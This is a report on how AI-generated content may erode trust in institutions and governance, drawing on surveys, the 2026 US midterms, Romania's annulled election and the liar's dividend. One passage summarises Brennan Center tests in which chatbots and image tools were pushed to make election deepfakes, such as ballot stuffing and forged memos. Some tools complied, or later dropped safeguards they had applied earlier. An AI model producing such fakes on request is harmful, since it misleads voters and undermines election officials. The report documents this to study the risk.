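# How AI-driven damage to public information affects trust in institutions and the capacity to govern

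## How information, trust, legitimacy and the capacity to govern depend on each other

Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, has made plausible content cheap to make. Checking whether content is genuine is still slow and costs money. Many researchers therefore worry that AI will damage the information a society relies on, that this will lower trust in markets and public institutions, and that governments weakened in this way will be unable to make and enforce rules for advanced AI, meaning the leading developers' most capable systems and the systems that succeed them.

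The worry that AI-driven damage to public information will weaken trust in institutions and the capacity to govern combines several claims, and people often treat evidence for one as if it proved the others. For example, a fake video that fools viewers shows that fakes can deceive people. It doesn't show that those viewers trusted their government less afterwards, that they then paid less tax, or that a regulator lost part of its budget.

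### The terms

A society's information ecosystem is the people, organisations and technologies through which it produces, checks, spreads and uses information. It includes newspapers, statistical offices, search engines, courts and family group chats. Epistemic security is the society's collective ability to produce and use reliable information, including under attack or in a crisis. This ability depends heavily on verification cost, the time and money needed to establish whether a claim or recording is genuine. Deepfakes (audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they didn't) raise that cost for recordings, which people used to accept mostly without checking. They also make it easier for someone caught on a genuine recording to claim that AI made it. The benefit from such a false denial is called the liar's dividend.

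Institutional trust is people's expectation that a public body will act competently and in their interest. Market trust is the expectation among buyers, savers and investors that sellers, banks, and published prices and accounts are honest. Surveys can measure both expectations, but they cannot establish trustworthiness, which is whether an institution deserves to be trusted. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, gives a usable test for governments: a trustworthy one keeps its promises or has exceptionally good reasons for breaking them, makes and enforces decisions relatively fairly, and delivers goods and services.

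Legitimacy is the belief that an institution has the right to decide, so that even those who dislike its decisions accept them. Levi treats trustworthiness as at best necessary for that belief, never sufficient. Her examples are the United States during Donald Trump's first presidency and Britain after the Brexit vote. By objective standards, both states still delivered services through long-established procedures. But Russian meddling in the 2016 election raised doubts about how Trump had come to office, and Britons disputed whether a single referendum was the right way to make so large a decision.

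Finally, governance capacity is the ability of a state or international body to find out what is happening, decide what to do, enforce the decision and correct it.

### Four links

With these terms the worry becomes a causal chain:

1. AI changes the quality of information.
2. Worse information lowers trust in markets and institutions.
3. Lower trust and legitimacy reduce compliance, revenue and political mandates, and with them governance capacity.
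4. Reduced capacity makes advanced AI harder to govern, and poorly governed AI does further damage to information, which leads back to link 1.

Link 1 works because AI-generated content takes less effort to produce than to check or counter. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, illustrates this with robocalls that reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024. The calls imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged voters to save their vote for November instead of using it in the primary. They cost next to nothing to make, but tracing them took a forensic investigation across several states. In March 2022, a crude deepfake of Ukraine's President Zelenskyy appearing to call for surrender was quickly debunked, but his government had to give attention to the rebuttal in the first weeks of an invasion.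 Both episodes show that defenders have to work to respond, though neither measures how much worse public information became. The draft adds that a flood of plausible, rule-abiding text can be a burden even if it isn't false, because somebody still has to read and check it. AI can also improve public information by making it easier to check, translate and explain, so link 1 is worded "changes" rather than "worsens".

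The political scientist David Easton supplied much of the vocabulary for link 2. He separated specific support, which people give to particular office-holders for what they do, from diffuse support, a slower-changing attachment to the system and its principles that the system can draw on in bad times. In *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, written after the Watergate scandal, Easton (1975) wondered whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president or another to distrust of all presidents. He remarked that the change of wording is slight, but "the attitudinal leap can be traumatic for a system". A fake recording of one minister affects specific support, which goes up and down anyway. Link 2 would threaten government as such only if a run of such episodes wore down diffuse support, and a drop in one politician's ratings is not evidence of that.

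Fair procedure comes into this account through the psychologist Tom Tyler's work on why people obey the law. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) models legitimacy as a felt obligation to obey, which leads to actual compliance and has two preconditions, a trustworthy government and just procedures. Most people, however, know the procedures only at second hand. Someone who has never sat in a courtroom judges the courts from news, relatives and a phone, so that judgement depends on the quality of the information they get. Fritz Scharpf, as Levi summarises him, distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from the voices and decision processes behind a policy, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well government carries the policy out. Bad information can harm both, because a ministry may be unable to tell what citizens want or may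 act on false figures.

The closest thing to a measurement of the link between information and trust comes from *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies. People with a more positive view of whether their national government draws on the best available evidence are 6.0 percentage points more likely to report high or moderately high trust in it. The next largest difference among the attitudes surveyed is 4.2 points, for the belief that government balances the interests of present and future generations. These figures control for country, personal background and whether the respondent voted for a governing party, but they are still associations. Trust may lead to the positive view of the government's use of evidence, since people who trust a government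 probably assume that it reads the evidence. The question also concerns the government's use of information, not the quality of the respondent's own news.

Link 3 rests on the observation that states get much of what they need without force. Levi calls paying taxes an example of quasi-voluntary compliance. Taxes are legally required, but people pay them partly because they have confidence in the government and feel obliged to, and because they know it can and will punish free-riders. Contingent consent applies to what a government can request but not require, such as volunteering for military service. A state that loses either kind of cooperation must spend more on enforcement or do without what people had provided.

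*Does Political Trust Matter?* (Devine, 2024) pooled 61 papers, with 329 coefficients and about 3.6 million observations, and found that trust had a weak to moderate relation to turnout, vote choice, policy preferences and compliance. The average correlation was 0.09 with preferences on immigration policy, which means that trust accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and −0.05 with voting for parties that reject the mainstream. About 77% of the data came from studies that questioned people only once, so they can't show which came first, and other research finds that votes and policy judgements also shape trust. The pooled results support a much more modest claim, at least for individuals in ordinary times, than Easton's view that no authorities in a modern mass society could make or carry out decisions without trust. Several scholars expect trust to matter most when a policy demands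 a sacrifice, which would make the averages misleading in an emergency, but Devine calls the evidence on policy preferences mixed.

Link 4 has been argued for but not yet measured. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reason that efforts to make individual AI systems safe work only if functioning institutions decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it. They argue that if AI weakens public consensus and regulatory enforcement, society loses the means to coordinate against more serious risks from AI. This logic is sound but incomplete, because nobody yet knows how much consensus or enforcement a country can lose before its AI policy suffers.

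### Institutions as processors of information

The same draft, building on work by Easton and Karl Deutsch in the 1960s, treats an institution as a system that handles information in three stages. In the input stage, people send it demands and facts by voting, petitioning, suing, protesting or filling in forms. In the processing stage, legislatures, courts, regulators and caseworkers turn these into decisions. In the feedback stage, the institution publishes rulings, explains policies and enforces them, in a form that people can understand, contest and use the next time they take part. Governance works when the stages connect, so that people's input affects officials' decisions and people can use what officials announce to correct them.

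AI can weaken these connections at each stage. It can fill the input channels, most plainly with machine-written submissions to public consultations. It can also move processing into systems whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct, and produce decisions that citizens can't effectively appeal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list seven failure modes of this kind, from a narrowing of public argument to the concentration of power in a few AI providers. Most of them can occur without false statements.

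This matters for the four-link chain because it can reduce the capacity to govern without first reducing trust. For example, a licensing office that must answer every letter might receive ten times as many as last year, all polite and accurate. The staff would fall behind, and decisions would take months longer. The office would lose capacity before any citizen's opinion of it changed, so a poll on trust would not detect the loss. Even if link 2 turns out to be weak, AI could still make governing harder.

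One counterargument is that societies adapt. Institutions found new procedures after the printing press and after the internet, without anyone designing the adjustment in advance, and on this view norms, markets and new habits of scepticism will absorb generative AI too. The draft replies that the time for adjustment may have shrunk from decades to years, and that AI may erode the capacity to adjust. The second point assumes that links 1 to 3 are strong, which is in dispute. The point about speed doesn't depend on those links, but it is a weaker objection because slow adaptation is harmful but does not amount to collapse.

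### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows why the strength of each link matters. In one country, half of adults trust the government, one in ten of the claims adults see about public affairs is false, and an AI regulator employs 500 inspectors. New AI tools then raise the share of false claims from 10% to 20%.

Suppose first that people don't lose trust easily and employers deduct most taxes from wages. Each one-point rise in the share of information that is false lowers trust by 0.3 points, and each point of lost trust cuts tax revenue by 0.2%. The regulator's staff shrinks by the same percentage as revenue, and each 1% loss of staff lets the false share rise by a further 0.25 points.

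Now suppose that people are already suspicious, so each point of falsehood lowers trust by 0.6 points. Most of them declare their own income, and each point of lost trust reduces revenue by 1%. The finance ministry protects pensions and cuts young agencies hardest, so the regulator loses 4% of its staff for each 1% of revenue lost. The value for the last step is still 0.25.

| | Weak links | Strong links |
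|---|---|---|
| Trust lost in the first round | 3 points | 6 points |
| Revenue lost in the first round | 0.6% | 6% |
| Inspectors lost in the first round | 3 | 120 |
| Further rise in the false share | 0.15 points | 6 points |
| Total rise in the false share after all rounds | 10.15 points | 25 points |

Multiplying the four strengths together gives the size of each round relative to the one before. With strong links the product is 0.6 × 1 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.6, and the rounds add up to 10 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 25 points. The country ends with 35% of claims false, 35% of adults trusting the government and 200 inspectors. With weak links the product is 0.015, and the shock is almost gone after one pass. If the product is 1 or more, the rounds never shrink, and the damage grows until something outside the chain stops it.

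Changing one number can undo most of this. If the suspicious country starts deducting taxes from wages, so that losing a point of trust again reduces revenue by only 0.2%, the product drops to 0.12 and the total rise shrinks to about 11.4 points, with the other links unchanged. A link can also change sign. A parliament alarmed by fakes may hire inspectors instead of dismissing them, and the loop then corrects itself.

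The table is not a forecast, because real-world estimates are missing for most of its numbers. Devine's correlations cover part of link 3, and they fit the left-hand column somewhat better.

### Present levels of trust, and a problem of timing

The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (June 2026) reports a survey of 33 member countries, conducted mostly between September and November 2025. Respondents rated their trust from 0 to 10. On average, 40% gave their national government a 6 or higher, which the OECD counts as high or moderately high trust, and 43% gave it a 4 or lower. The share giving 6 or higher was larger for the armed forces (66%), the police (63%), the courts (54%) and local government (46%), and smaller for parliaments (37%) and political parties (26%).

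The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which covers 48 countries and territories, puts trust in news at 37%, after three years at 40%. This is the lowest level since the institute began asking in 2015. In the United States it is 25%. The OECD, by contrast, found that trust in the news media rose slightly between 2023 and 2025, from 39% to 41% in the countries it surveyed both times. Timing helps reconcile the two findings. The institute's figure was flat over those years and fell only in the 2026 edition, after the OECD had finished most of its interviews.

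Part of the fall may come from people moving from newspapers and broadcasters to social media, where only 22% trust the news they find, and a few to chatbots, where 20% do. This shift lowers the average even if nobody thinks less of any particular outlet, and trust in the most widely used news brands has held up better than trust in news overall. Still, the Reuters Institute thinks that concern about the information environment explains more of this year's fall than the conduct of news organisations does. Worry about telling real from fake online rose by 4 points to 62%, and in Western Europe the institute connects the rise partly with deepfakes and "AI slop", low-quality content that machines produce in bulk. This is an informed reading of the survey that points towards link 2, but it doesn't test the link.

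Low trust in government predates generative AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but Easton was already worrying about American distrust in 1975. The Reuters Institute cites research on a long international decline of trust in governments and parties, with a marked drop for parliaments after the 2008 financial crisis. Greece had the steepest fall in the OECD's account. More than half of Greeks tended to trust their government in 2004, but only 7% did in 2012, during a depression that shrank the economy by a quarter.

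If anything, the recent figures fit the theory even less well. In the 18 countries with data for every wave, the share of people with high or moderately high trust in national government fell from 43.2% in 2021 to 40.8% in 2023, then rose to 42.7% in 2025. The OECD suggests that the early fall reflected inflation and the fading of a pandemic boost. Trust then recovered between 2023 and 2025, while generative AI went from a novelty to an everyday tool. The share who think government decisions draw on the best evidence was 42% in 2025, unchanged from 2023. If AI-generated falsehoods were weakening the public's belief that government relies on facts, one would expect to see a decline in this measure first.

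Between 2023 and 2025, trust in national government fell from 34% to 22% in France but rose from 37% to 51% in Korea and from 36% to 59% in Iceland. People in all three countries could use much the same AI tools, so national politics is a more likely cause of swings this large. In Korea, the share of people who saw decisions as evidence-based rose by 11 percentage points over the same period. Whether people feel heard also matters. An OECD (2026) release reports a 47-percentage-point gap in trust between those who think the political system gives them a say and those who don't.

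The series rules out a large, fast fall in trust across all these countries since generative AI arrived. It does not rule out smaller effects hidden by recovery from the pandemic and inflation, or effects on some groups only. The gap in trust between people with more and less education has widened substantially since 2021. Worse information could also reduce trust only after a long delay, just as better government may be slow to raise it. In Greece, trust never rose above 37% in the decade after its low, and it fell from 32% to 24% between 2023 and 2025 although the economy and public administration had improved.

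### When distrust is deserved

Some political theorists reject the assumption made so far that a fall in trust is damage. Pippa Norris, whose position Devine summarises, doubts that trust is always good for a political system, and some evidence supports her. Surveys find high political trust in Russia, a corrupt and undemocratic state. The OECD suggests that when people trust the police more than political parties, they may be showing a healthy "skeptical trust", checking whether institutions meet their expectations.

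Devine partly answers whether low trust turns people into watchful critics. Such critics should protest and boycott more, but the pooled correlation between trust and such activity is 0.01, practically zero. Lower trust does go with lower turnout, so distrustful citizens seem to withdraw from politics more often than they scrutinise it. This is evidence against the hope that distrust will energise democracy, but it doesn't show that the distrust is mistaken, since a person might stop voting because parliament really is corrupt.

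It is therefore better to measure how well trust matches trustworthiness. Bad information can make people trust an institution too little or too much. Fakes may turn people against a competent electoral office. Cheaply produced, flattering content may also win a corrupt government trust it hasn't earned, which a trust survey would record as an improvement. A study that finds falling trust also needs evidence of how the institution behaved before it can show harm.

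The distinction makes no immediate difference to link 3. The budget shortfall is the same whether taxpayers withhold money because the treasury is corrupt or because a forged recording has made them distrust an honest one. But the remedies have little in common. A corrupt treasury has to reform, while an honest one has to get a believable denial to taxpayers before the filing deadline.

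## Elections: the United States in 2026 and Romania in 2024

Claims need to be checked faster in an election than in most public business, because a correction after polling day comes too late to change votes. Elections also depend on losers accepting the result. An election can therefore provide evidence on the first two links of the chain: whether AI makes public information worse, and whether worse information lowers trust in an institution.

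### The forecasts for 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. About half the world's population lived in countries holding national elections that year. The same month, robocalls using an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice went out in New Hampshire, where Biden still won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, ruled within weeks that existing limits on robocalls cover AI voices. It later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

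AI caused less deception in the 2024 elections than many people expected. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

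These findings are a poor guide to 2026, because American campaigns had hardly begun to use the tools.

### AI advertising in the midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which decided control of Congress, were the largest test so far of AI in a campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the whole 2024 cycle. Its first count for the new cycle, published in May, was $19.7 million (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By early September it had identified 164 ads costing just under $80 million. The group's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put spending up to 11 October at $137 million, which paid for 220 ads in 34 states, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the vote, Deck's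 *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million.

This was a small sum by the standards of American politics, though large for a new technique. In the two weeks to 11 October, advertisers spent about $463 million on Senate races alone, more than three times the AI ad spending the project had found in the whole cycle to date.

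The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes how the project calculates its totals. Staff follow news reports of AI ads, search for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, and flag suspicious visuals in the advertising they already monitor. They then take the estimated spending on each ad from AdImpact, a commercial tracking firm. The project calls its figures an undercount because this method misses AI use that is neither noticed nor disclosed. However, the figures may be too high as a measure of deception. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that AI sometimes only replaced stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, and the total still includes the whole cost of such an ad.

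Republican campaigns and groups paid for 81% of the 220 ads and Democrats for 12%. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, told Rogelberg that Republican leaders' support for AI had made their voters more tolerant of such ads. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Democratic operatives were warier, partly because of privacy risks and fears for their own jobs. The same report describes Republican strategists using AI to simulate how voters would react to events and to track shifts in opinion on social media. The ad count doesn't cover this work, which voters never see.

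Only 27% of the ads had a disclaimer saying they contained AI. No federal law required one, although about 30 states had some kind of disclosure rule. In September, 69% of the ads had no disclaimer, and these accounted for 78% of the spending, so sponsors spent more on the average unlabelled ad than on the average labelled one. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said.

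### What a synthetic candidate says

Texas had the best-known examples. In January, Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general and a candidate for the Republican Senate nomination, shared a partly AI-made video of his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Few viewers would have taken it for real footage. After winning the nomination, Paxton released a much more realistic ad against his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. It shows an AI-made Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and talking about God and gender.

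That ad is hard to classify as true or false. Josephine Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, found that it drew on things Talarico had really said, but combined them, changed some of the wording and sometimes removed the context. Such a mixture can take more work to verify than a complete fabrication. A fact-checker can simply reject an invented quotation, but checking this ad meant comparing each line of the monologue with the original speech, and the result was a paragraph of qualifications that few viewers would read.

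Another video showed a synthetic Talarico reading tweets, with a disclosure in small, faint type. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, told KEYT that he hadn't noticed the label on first viewing. Even if the tweets were real, he said, "seeing the candidate read them lands differently". A label saying "made with AI" would not have corrected that impression, because viewers couldn't tell from it which words the candidate wrote.

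An ad in New York went further and showed a scene that never took place. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Chris Walker, 2026) describes the ad, which was unlabelled and shows Governor Kathy Hochul walking beside New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and telling him not to say "affordable". State rules are often looser for satire, which gives sponsors an obvious defence. When New York Democrats complained to election officials that an AI ad by the Republican campaign for governor lacked labels, the candidate replied that it was satire.

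### What voters met and believed

*Scripps News poll* (Rafferty, 2026) reports that 43% of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. This large share is hard to interpret. People can report being fooled only if they later found out, so the poll misses anyone who still believes a fake. It may also include people who wrongly decided that a genuine ad was AI-made. The result does show that many voters had lost confidence in their ability to tell real ads from AI-made ones, which matters for link 2 whether or not they were right about particular ads.

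Far fewer people used AI to look up information about the election. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot about it. They also describe work by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler on logs of conversations with chatbots, in which 5 to 18% of queries were political. Most of these asked for facts, such as the date of the election. Users much less often asked whom to vote for. (Whether chatbots can change people's political views is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

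Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, tested chatbots and the AI summaries in search results on who could vote and when, where and how to do it. Some models refused to answer, but answers on most of these topics were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time. If each of the 8% of adults had asked one question about voting procedures, roughly one adult in 200 would have received a wrong answer. The true number could be higher, since people also read AI summaries in search results without thinking of them as chatbots. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so Spanish-speaking voters face a higher-than-average risk of getting a wrong answer.

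*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, ran between February and August 2026. The researchers used material from the profiles and social media feeds of people who deny election results to put false claims to six chatbots, for example that officials had rigged voting machines or that non-citizens vote in large numbers. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, but they made smaller mistakes. Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

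The results for images, audio and video were much worse. Every tool the researchers tried produced convincing false content, including a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some tools fulfilled the request but left out the most incriminating detail. Runway, a video and image generator, drew the requested scene of someone tampering with mail ballots but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. When the researchers gave that image to Google's Gemini, it changed the letters to ballots at their request.

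They then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots answered wrongly, sometimes about images they had made themselves. The chatbots still failed in a follow-up test after a California law began requiring companies to attach information on an image's origin and offer free detection tools. Asking a chatbot is probably the easiest check a voter could try, but on this evidence it does not work.

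When the researchers repeated the image requests in October, safeguards had weakened in two chatbots and improved in one. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT, which had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring, now answered with cartoons. Developers can evidently prevent realistic fakes when they choose to. The tests did not measure how many such images voters saw.

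### Did the ads change votes?

Before the election, The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* quoted strategists and experts who thought deepfake ads were working. NPR reported afterward that the ads had not swayed voters. The result in Texas appears to support NPR's report, because Talarico won despite being among the candidates whom opponents deepfaked most.

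An election result can't show whether fake ads worked, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Suppose a candidate would have won by five points, but fakes persuade 2% of voters to switch to her opponent. Her lead shrinks by four points, because each switch takes a vote from her and gives it to her opponent. She still wins by one point, so the fakes appear to have failed even though they nearly changed the outcome. An ad can also appear to have worked when it lost votes for the candidate who ran it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Josephine Walker that Paxton might have done better to rely on Talarico's own words, because voters on both sides distrust AI. If she is right, the ad may have won Talarico some votes.

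Comparing many races would not remove the problem. Sponsors spend most on races they expect to be close, so the candidates they target already differ from other candidates. Republicans also paid for most of the ads while a Republican was president, and the president's party usually loses ground in midterms, so Republicans could have lost races even if the ads helped them. Measuring the effect would require something like showing an AI version of an ad in randomly chosen television markets and a conventional version in others, then surveying people in both.

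NPR's conclusion is still probably roughly right, because political ads rarely change many votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments estimated the average persuasive effect of campaign contact in American general elections at about zero. Alexander Coppock and colleagues ran 59 randomised experiments with ads during the 2016 campaign and found that seeing one moved vote choice by less than a percentage point on average. Those ads contained no deepfakes of opponents, and a realistic deepfake might be more persuasive, but it would have to be far more persuasive to decide a race that wasn't close.

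Fakes can do harm without changing any votes. Ridout expects candidates to spend more time answering false claims and less explaining what they would do in office, and an expert told PolitiFact the same. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Josephine Walker that viewers who know a clip is synthetic may still feel worse about the person in it. Ridout also worries about voters who decide they can't know what to believe and so believe nothing.

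### Confidence in the count

Fakes could damage an election without changing any votes, by convincing people that officials had miscounted them. The best-known ads of 2026 were poorly suited to this because they attacked individual candidates, which threatened only what David Easton called specific support. A forged memo about millions of ineligible voters, like the one in the Brennan Center's tests, would threaten diffuse support, his term for support for the political system itself.

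Bode and Groome report survey findings, presented by the political scientist Lia Merivaki, that election officials worry most about whether AI gives accurate information about elections and whether AI-made content will undermine public trust in the process. Officials regard trust as their most valuable asset, but they can't control what AI systems produce about their work. Many also lack the staff and skills to use AI, for instance to write guidance tailored to their county, and they have little contact with the companies that make it. These concerns show a weakness in governance capacity, but they are officials' expectations about public trust and don't measure it.

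AI's effect on trust in elections is hard to measure because people trust an election less when their side loses. After the 2020 presidential election, 59% of voters told Pew that officials had run it well. After the 2024 election, the first presidential contest since generative AI became widely available, 88% did. Confidence rose among one party's voters and fell among the other's.

| Voters who said the election was run well | 2020 | 2024 |
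|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | 21% | 93% |
| Biden or Harris voters | 94% | 84% |
| All voters | 59% | 88% |

Confidence among Trump voters rose 72 points, which better voting procedures can't explain. Their candidate won, and this time he did not spend the weeks after the vote claiming fraud. Harris voters in 2024 were also far more confident than Trump voters had been in 2020, although the tools for making fakes had improved greatly. The losing candidate's statements about the count seem to have mattered much more than the technology.

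The same pattern would distort a comparison between the midterms of 2022 and 2026. Democrats held the White House in 2022 and Republicans held it in 2026, so the parties had different reasons to be pleased or suspicious. A fall in overall confidence might show only that the more distrustful party had lost. Better evidence that AI was responsible would be, for example, a fall among winners as well as losers, or a larger fall among people who had seen many fakes than among similar voters who had seen few. Wesleyan's count and the Brennan Center's tests measured neither. The midterms therefore provide good evidence that AI-made content has become common in campaigns, but very little evidence about whether it lowers trust in elections.

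### Romania's annulled election

Romania went through a more severe crisis with much less AI. In the first round of its presidential election on 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, came first with 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right candidate, beat the sitting prime minister to second place by fewer than 3,000 votes. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis published intelligence documents about the campaign, and on 6 December the court annulled the whole election. The run-off was two days away, and Romanians abroad had already started voting in it.

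The court's ruling referred to undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence". The documents, however, mostly described older methods. About 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Influencers had promoted Georgescu without disclosing that they were paid, and one donor had paid TikTok users about $381,000. TikTok had failed to mark his videos as election content, which gave them wider reach than those of his rivals. AI was involved mainly through TikTok's recommendation system, which selects what each user sees. Deepfakes and machine-written text played at most a minor part.

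The documents compared the operation to Russian campaigns elsewhere but did not prove that Russia had directed it. Later that month the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced one of the suspicious TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The party had apparently paid for general messages about the election that ended up helping Georgescu.

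The court couldn't establish how many votes the manipulation had moved, the same problem that makes the Texas result so hard to interpret. It knew that someone had broken the rules and that an obscure candidate had come first, but many Romanians were angry about prices and the parties in power, and might have voted for an outsider anyway. The argument for annulment was that voters can't choose freely when one candidate's campaign is hidden from them and from the authorities, and that the gap between second and third place was so narrow that even a small effect could have changed the run-off. The argument against it was that the court had cancelled about nine million votes on its own initiative, four days after confirming them, based on intelligence summaries that nobody could test in a hearing. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, did not judge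 the ruling itself, but said in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone.

If legitimacy depends on fair procedure, as Levi, Sacks and Tyler argue, the court was likely to lose support because of the way it acted, even among people who feared Georgescu. Lasconi, who would have faced him in the run-off, condemned the decision as an attack on democracy. Tens of thousands of people protested in Bucharest in January. Iohannis, who had stayed in office past the end of his term because of the annulment, resigned in February under threat of impeachment. In March the electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, and the court upheld the ban.

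Romanians kept voting after the annulment. Turnout in the first round of the rerun, on 4 May 2025, was 53%, about the same as in November. George Simion, a hard-right candidate who had promised to restore Georgescu to public life, won 41%. He and Georgescu had together received about 37% in November, so the annulment had not reduced support for candidates hostile to the establishment. Turnout rose to nearly 65% in the run-off on 18 May, when Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, beat Simion by 54% to 46%. High turnout is an ambiguous sign of trust, since people may also vote because they are alarmed, but it does show that most of the electorate still thought the result would count.

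Simion conceded on election night. Two days later he asked the Constitutional Court to annul the election because of foreign interference, as it had annulled the earlier vote in December. The judges unanimously refused.

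## Real evidence dismissed as fake: the liar's dividend

The liar's dividend depends on people mistaking a real recording for a fake. The deepfakes of the 2026 midterms raised the opposite worry, that voters would mistake fakes for real recordings. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who named the liar's dividend in 2019, expected it to grow as the public learned how convincing fabricated video can be. The liar doesn't have to use AI, and very few deepfakes need to be in circulation. AI can therefore make true information less useful while adding hardly any false information, and counting fakes wouldn't measure this damage.

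A false denial can work by making people unsure of the evidence or by rallying supporters against whoever supposedly made the fake. Bashar al-Assad took the first approach when, as president of Syria, he dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "you can forge anything these days". Jim Fouts, an American mayor, took the second when he blamed his opponents for "phony" tapes of him insulting women and Black people, although experts had confirmed the tapes were real. Better evidence might answer the first kind of denial, but it is less likely to help against the second because loyal supporters may not want to know whether the evidence is real.

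### How doubt makes lying cheaper

A hypothetical example shows how the first route works. A video appears to show a politician taking a bribe. Viewers can't tell a good fake from a genuine recording by looking, so they have to rely on how common they think fakes are among such videos. If they believe that one in ten is fake, they start out 90% confident that this one is real.

The politician then calls the video a deepfake. Viewers assume that every politician framed by a fake would deny it, and that half of those caught on a genuine video would falsely deny it. Among 100 such videos, the 10 fakes produce 10 honest denials and the 90 genuine videos produce 45 false ones. So 45 of the 55 denials are false, and viewers' confidence that the video is real drops from 90% to 82%. By Bayes' rule, if *f* is the share of videos that viewers believe are fake and *d* is the share of guilty politicians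 they expect to deny, their confidence after a denial is (1 − *f*)*d* ÷ [(1 − *f*)*d* + *f*].

Suppose also that the politician loses 20 points of support by apologizing, which confirms the video. If he denies it and viewers are certain it is real, he loses 30 points, because they punish the lie as well as the bribe. If viewers are less certain, the loss from denying it is proportional to their confidence.

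| Believed share of fakes | Confidence before the denial | Confidence after the denial | Support lost by denying | Support lost by apologising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 29 points | 20 points |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 25 points | 20 points |
| 20% | 80% | 67% | 20 points | 20 points |
| 30% | 70% | 54% | 16 points | 20 points |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 10 points | 20 points |

Lying becomes the better choice once viewers think that more than one in five such videos is fake. The true share of fakes doesn't affect this choice, so news reports that exaggerate the number of deepfakes help the liar as much as actual deepfakes would.

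The liar's dividend shrinks if viewers learn how often guilty politicians lie. Suppose viewers believe that 30% of videos are fake and expect every guilty politician to deny. A denial then leaves them 70% confident that a video is real, and a politician who lies loses 21 points, slightly more than one who apologises. But an innocent politician framed by a fake would lose the same 21 points, because viewers would give that denial no weight either.

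### Experiments with false denials

*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made offensive remarks. The researchers randomly varied the politician's supposed response. Some participants saw no response, and others saw a claim that the story was fake. In one version, the politician said that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

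False claims of misinformation worked well against written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim that the report was misinformation. Even people from the opposing party became less hostile.

The claims mostly failed against video. In February 2021, neither appealing to uncertainty nor blaming opponents significantly raised support. When the experiment was repeated in November 2022, appealing to uncertainty failed again, but blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. By then, more participants had heard of deepfakes (92%, up from 78%), and the recent midterm elections may have strengthened party loyalty. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

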